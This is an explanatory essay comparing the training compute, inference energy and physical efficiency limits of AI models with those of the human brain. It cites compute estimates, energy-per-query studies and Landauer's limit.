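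Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" drew on Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its six anchors ranged from the computation in a human lifetime to that in the whole of evolution. Three of those in between assumed a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain, and differed in how long it would have to work before getting feedback. The other used the size of the genome to estimate the number of adjustable values. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then estimated how quickly computation would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies' budgets would grow.

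Her central estimate was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate research would be enough and that training on short tasks might produce it. Most of the change came from judgments about software, which evidence about the brain can't settle.

### What developers spend on training

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

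Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes the company as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports that the total includes reinforcement learning.

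| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| A human lifetime to about age 32 (Erdil) | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, the largest known training run | About 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All AI development up to early 2025 (Erdil's guess) | 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ |
| Evolution (Cotra) | About 10⁴¹ |
| Physical ceiling for evolution (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. The statement also covers only released models, so it gives no figure for the unreleased version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

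Figures for other companies are even less certain. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that most published numbers are outside estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30. If the Grok 4 figure were wrong by that much, the true figure could be anywhere from below 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁸. About half of all models have no estimate, and almost none of the past year's leading models have one.

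When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for filling gaps in a database, but they are not evidence of how much computation a given score requires, because they are derived from the scores.

Even a company's engineers might disagree about which computation to count toward a model's total. Epoch AI says pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, used to take up 90% to 99% of it. Developers now also use larger models to generate training material for smaller ones. If a small model learns from the answers of a model that took 100 times as much computation to train, the small model's total leaves out most of the computation that produced its abilities.

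Still, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used 50 times the central estimate for a human lifetime. That fits Erdil's view that the brain has better algorithms, but the brain may instead do 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A lifetime would then come to 10²⁶ FLOP, and most Claude models would have had less computation than a person. We can't tell from their benchmark scores which explanation is right.

### Why a fixed threshold doesn't last

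Suppose that somebody trains the first AI to match people at everything, and that it takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The next developer would probably need less. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated in 2025 that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same performance a year later with a sixth of the computation. At that rate, the requirement would fall like this:

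| Time since the first success | Computation needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 18 months | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

After two years, repeating the first success would take 1/36 of the original computation, which is well within Erdil's range for a human lifetime. If the largest training runs also kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 25 times as large by then, and a frontier developer would have 900 times (25 × 36) the computation needed to repeat that success.

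The steady fall in the table is an idealisation, since some improvements work only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A developer who tried to repeat the first success with a much smaller run could lose part of the benefit. The sixfold rate is also based on benchmark scores, so it could be quite different for abilities that benchmarks measure badly. And it describes how fast the computation needed to reach a level falls once some model has reached it, not how much computation the first success will take.

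Lawmakers face the same problem when they set compute thresholds for regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute a starting point when it supported a California AI safety law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss some capable models, and that many recent improvements came from algorithms.

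### Thinking longer instead of training more

A developer can also get better results from a model without further training by letting it work longer. OpenAI's o3, for example, did better on the first version of the ARC benchmark when it used more computation per puzzle.

On a long project, running a model can take a large amount of computation even compared with training it, and a training threshold wouldn't count any of that computation. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours ran for a combined total of roughly 100 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation they used. If each agent had continuously used one chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the central estimate for a human lifetime.

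Erdil expects the first human-level AI to make up for worse algorithms with more computation, in both training and use. Companies can afford this because they can train a model once and run many copies, while each person has to learn everything separately. A training run that uses 1,000 times as much computation as a brain does during childhood could still be worthwhile if it produces a million AI workers. But extra computation during use helps only if the model can recognise a better answer, which is easy with a proof checker and much harder when choosing a research project.

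### How much data a model needs

Language models learn from far more text than any person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 1.3 billion words in 30 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 10,000 times as much.

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch, so counting only words exaggerates the difference. But people blind from birth receive much less of this information and grow up just as intelligent, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

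The extra data makes training more expensive. For a standard language model, engineers use a simple approximation:

> Training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

In this comparison, parameters correspond to the brain's synapses. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so its training took 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the same model could have learned as much from a thousandth of the text, it would have needed a thousandth of the computation.

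By this formula, training performed about 90 trillion operations for each parameter. On Erdil's figures, each synapse performs only 1 billion to 100 billion operations in 30 years. The brain has hundreds of times as many connections as the model but uses each one much less. Erdil suggests that much of the brain's advantage may come from being able to train a very large network with limited data and computation. If researchers learned to do the same, the computation that general intelligence requires could drop suddenly instead of by a steady factor each year.

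### What rare skills show about the amount required

If a model can do something that few people can do, the computation behind it was enough for that skill. The proofs of 2026 therefore rule out some of the most pessimistic views about how much computation is needed. All the computation that AI companies have ever used for training and experiments is far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, so machines didn't need to repeat evolution to do mathematics at this level.

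The same result does not show how much computation general intelligence needs. Some skills, such as mental arithmetic, are rare among people but need very little computation. The most demanding ability on the list determines how much computation an AGI needs, and we have no reason to think people find that ability difficult; it might be handling objects in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The breadth of the newest models' abilities is more informative than any single proof. The same training gave them university-level knowledge of many subjects, skill at programming and the ability to learn unfamiliar games, so developers evidently don't have to repeat the full computation for each ability. This makes the higher estimates of the computation needed for general mental work less likely, but leaves open how much judgment or physical skill will require.

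It is just as hard to tell from a failure how much more computation a model needs. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly at the ARC-AGI-3 games, but changing the harness alone nearly tripled its score on the public games, so the poor result was not good evidence that it needed far more training.

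## How much energy general intelligence needs

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of two LED light bulbs. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had a capacity of 300 million watts by April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is enough power for 15 million brains. But the data centre serves a huge number of people at once, so it is fairer to compare the energy each needs to answer a question, to learn, or to finish a whole task. These three comparisons give very different results.

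Watts measure how fast something uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a brain, which runs on 20 watts, uses 20 Wh every hour.

### Answering a question

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated how much energy a large language model uses to answer one query. They simulated a busy server with eight H100 chips, which draws about 7,000 watts and works on many queries at once. Leaving out some detail, the calculation is:

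> Energy per query = server power × data-centre overhead × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server produces per second

Models with more than 200 billion parameters used a median of 0.31 Wh for a typical answer of about 300 tokens, as much as a human brain uses in 56 seconds. For a long reasoning answer of about 5,000 tokens, they used a median of 3.91 Wh, as much as a brain uses in 12 minutes.

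Three hundred tokens is about 225 words. A person typing 40 words a minute would need more than five minutes to write that much, and their brain would use nearly 2 Wh, about six times as much as the model. But naming the capital of France takes a person only a second or two, and far less energy than the model uses.

Oviedo and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low figures, but other evidence supports their estimates. Google measured 0.24 Wh for a typical request to its Gemini apps, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how the company calculated it. Oviedo and colleagues say some widely quoted estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume a server that handles queries inefficiently. The simulated models date from 2024 and 2025, so the frontier models of late 2026 could use much more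 or less energy.

*The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) describes a test of 40 openly available models on the same 1,000 prompts. Models used 30 times as much energy on average when they reasoned, mainly because they wrote much more text. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models used 18 Wh for all the prompts without reasoning and 9,462 Wh with it. The test didn't use the efficient set-up of a commercial service, so the ratios are more informative than the totals.

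### Learning

Over 30 years, a brain running at 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours (MWh, a million watt-hours). For comparison, take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below. An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at best. If it achieves 40% of that during training and draws 700 watts, the sum is:

> Chip time = 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds
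>
> Energy = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds × 700 watts = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

A gigawatt-hour is 1,000 MWh, so the chips use about 9,200 times as much energy as the brain. By the central estimate of the brain's speed, this is because the model does roughly 100 times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years and uses about 90 times as much energy for each step.

The data centre's total is higher, because the chips use only about 40% of its power, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment. But Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do 47% to 82% more computation per watt than the H100.

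| | Energy | Number of brains it could run for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One brain for 30 years | 5.3 MWh | 1 |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, H100 chips only | 49 GWh | 9,200 |
| The same run, whole data centre | About 120 GWh | 23,000 |
| The same run on Blackwell chips, whole data centre | 67 to 83 GWh | 13,000 to 16,000 |

Larger training runs have used more energy. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that training xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Developers also use computation for experiments and for models they never release. At the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development. Creating a model could therefore take more than four times as much energy as the table shows.

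However, all of a model's users share the energy that went into training it. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. Dividing 120 GWh among a billion people gives 120 Wh each, which a brain uses in six hours. If a model has more than about 23,000 users, its training energy per user is less than one brain uses in 30 years. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy for developing the model. A brain uses that much in just under two minutes.

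### Finishing a task

A single query is only a small part of many jobs. ARC Prize published costs for both people and models on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which allows a comparison over a whole task. Human testers earned about $12.78 per game before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, which is about 27 times the testers' pay.

The prices are a poor guide to energy use. As ARC Prize points out, most of a person's fee pays for their time. A brain uses 30 Wh in a 90-minute session of about nine games, or 3.3 Wh per game. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 3.3 Wh of electricity would cost 0.067 cents, about 1/19,000 of the fee. The price of using a model has to cover chips, buildings, salaries and research as well as electricity, and may include a profit or a discount.

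Even so, the price is enough to show that Astra used more energy than a brain. If electricity made up just 1% of the $342, Astra used about 17,000 Wh per game, more than 5,000 times as much as a brain. The two would be equal only if electricity made up two millionths of the price. A game also requires many queries, and one long reasoning query, at 3.91 Wh, would use more energy than a brain does in the whole game.

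Better software can reduce energy use without any change to the chips. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens in the one that preserved its reasoning. In the standard harness, running Astra cost $49,791 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and $26,098 at the maximum setting, which also gave a much better score. A model that plans badly can use more energy on extra moves than it saves by reasoning less.

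The human energy figure is harder to estimate for a problem that nobody has solved. If the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents had each used one 700-watt chip for all 88 hours, they would have consumed about 620 MWh, enough to run a brain for 3,500 years. The brains of 100 mathematicians would use the same amount in 35 years of thinking, and mathematicians had been working on the problem for much longer than that. One chip per agent is only a guess, so the true figure could be very different.

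### Brain, body or civilisation

All these comparisons count only the brain, which can't live without a body. Altman counted much more at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He included 20 years of food, and then the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between a person answering a question and a model that has already been trained, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure.

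Altman's claim about single questions is reasonable. By his own figure of 0.34 Wh per question, a model uses less energy than a brain on any question that would take a person more than about a minute. His comparison still drew criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, and Gizmodo describes a cold reception online.

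It is also fair to count all the food a person eats, though this doesn't change the result much. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so the whole body runs on roughly 100 watts. Over twenty years that comes to about 18 MWh, and a training run of 120 GWh would still equal the energy nearly 7,000 people use in their first twenty years.

The 100 billion ancestors are the weak part of the argument. AI needed those ancestors too, because language models learn from text that people wrote and run on chips that people invented. If we count the ancestors for a person, we have to count them for the machine, and they cancel out.

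A different objection is that people use energy whether or not anyone asks them a question. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, which found that a brain doing a demanding task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. The extra cost of hard thought is therefore about one watt. The choice of boundary changes the comparison by a factor of more than 1,000:

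| What we count for the person | Power | Time to use 0.31 Wh | Time to use 3.91 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the extra energy of hard thought | 1 watt | 19 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| The brain | 20 watts | 56 seconds | 12 minutes |
| The whole body | 100 watts | 11 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| An average American household's electricity | 1,200 watts | 1 second | 12 seconds |

The brain is a guide to how efficient a thinking machine could be. The machine's effect on the climate should be judged by the extra energy it uses, because a person whose work it takes over still eats and heats their home.

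### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing information always releases heat. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, it no longer holds any trace of whether the cell contained a 0 or a 1 before. That information can't simply vanish, so the difference ends up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum is:

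> Energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. At that limit, twenty watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This figure is the source of the upper limit on the brain's computation in Carlsmith's report.

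Brains and chips both use far more energy than the lower limit for erasing a bit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements showing that a blowfly's visual system uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, roughly 17 million times the limit. If a human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, about 7 million times the limit for one bit. The H100 in the training example uses about 590 million times the limit per FLOP. Each FLOP erases many bits, so the true gaps for the human brain and the H100 are smaller.

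The brain's advantage in these figures depends on how much computation it does, which nobody knows. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, the brain would be no more efficient than the chip, but at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it would be nearly 9,000 times as efficient.

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, go much further and estimate that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. They modelled groups of neurons as spheres and calculated that a brain could do up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would require at least 2.37 watts. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, infers that evolution may have brought the brain almost to its limit.

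But the result follows from Ma and Guo's very high estimate of the brain's computation. The same calculation with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s puts the brain about 8,000 times above the limit. Ma and Guo also call their figure for the limit "merely a rough reference". In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit, because a neuron uses complicated machinery just to send one bit along its length.

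*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were in 2023. These chips can't get close to Landauer's limit because a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times that minimum energy, each operation involves many switches, and charging the wires between them also takes energy. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years.

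### How brains save energy

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (*Current Biology*, 2026), Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues group the brain's advantages under its architecture, signalling and way of learning.

A computer's architecture affects how much energy it needs because moving data can take much more energy than computing with it. On a modern chip, adding two numbers may take 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), but fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. The brain largely avoids this transfer because the synapses that store what it has learned also take part in the computation.

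The brain's signals are sparse. A neuron could fire 500 times a second and would carry the most information at 250, but the average is about four. Synapses pass on only about 20% of the signals that reach them. According to Quanta Magazine, evolution favoured the most information per unit of energy rather than speed, and by that standard the best rate is below ten times a second.

Chip designers can't supply the brain's ability to learn from little data, because that depends on a better learning algorithm.

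Toyoizumi and colleagues also note that the brain's energy use changes little between rest and work. They suggest that the brain may save energy by doing useful processing in the background, so that it has less to do when something happens. A standard chatbot, by contrast, starts computing when it receives a query. The idea that background processing saves energy is still a hypothesis, and much of the brain's background activity has little to do with thought. At least half of the brain's energy goes to keeping neurons charged and ready to fire, and the brain also has to regulate the body. Toyoizumi and colleagues recommend borrowing principles from biology where they help, not copying the brain for its own sake.

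### Whether energy could prevent general AI

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues that energy is a serious and perhaps insurmountable barrier to any artificial general intelligence on today's kind of chip. Stiefel and Coggan start from a detailed simulation of 10 million mouse brain neurons, which drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to cover one second of activity. Scaling this up to a human brain and correcting for the slow speed, they conclude that computers are 2.7 × 10¹³ times less efficient than brains. A machine three times as capable as one person would then need about 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

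Stiefel and Coggan's arithmetic matters less than their premise. They accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain, however clever its program. That was easier to believe in 2023. Since then, models running in ordinary data centres have learned unfamiliar games and proved famous theorems. These models may still lack some human abilities, but if the premise were right, they shouldn't have been able to do these things either.

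General AI looks unlikely to need more electricity for a single training run than anyone could supply. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Sixteen gigawatts is little more than 1% of American generating capacity, but the largest US power plant produces only about 7 gigawatts, so a company might have to spread the work over several sites. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, since companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the power.

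Energy is much more likely to limit how many copies of a general AI can run. If each copy needs one H100 running constantly, roughly what the central estimate of the brain's computation implies, it would use about 1,750 watts, including its share of the rest of the data centre. That is nearly 90 times as much as a brain uses. The world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for 17 million copies. Giving one to each of the world's 8 billion people would take 14,000 gigawatts, about 12 times the generating capacity of the United States.

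If hardware keeps improving at its current rate, that requirement would fall to a twelfth in a little over seven years. Better algorithms could lower it sooner, though Oviedo and colleagues warn that cheaper AI can increase total energy use because people find more uses for it. But the first general AI might be much less efficient than this. If each copy needed 100 chips, 30 gigawatts would run only about 170,000 copies, and their owners would probably reserve them for work worth the cost.
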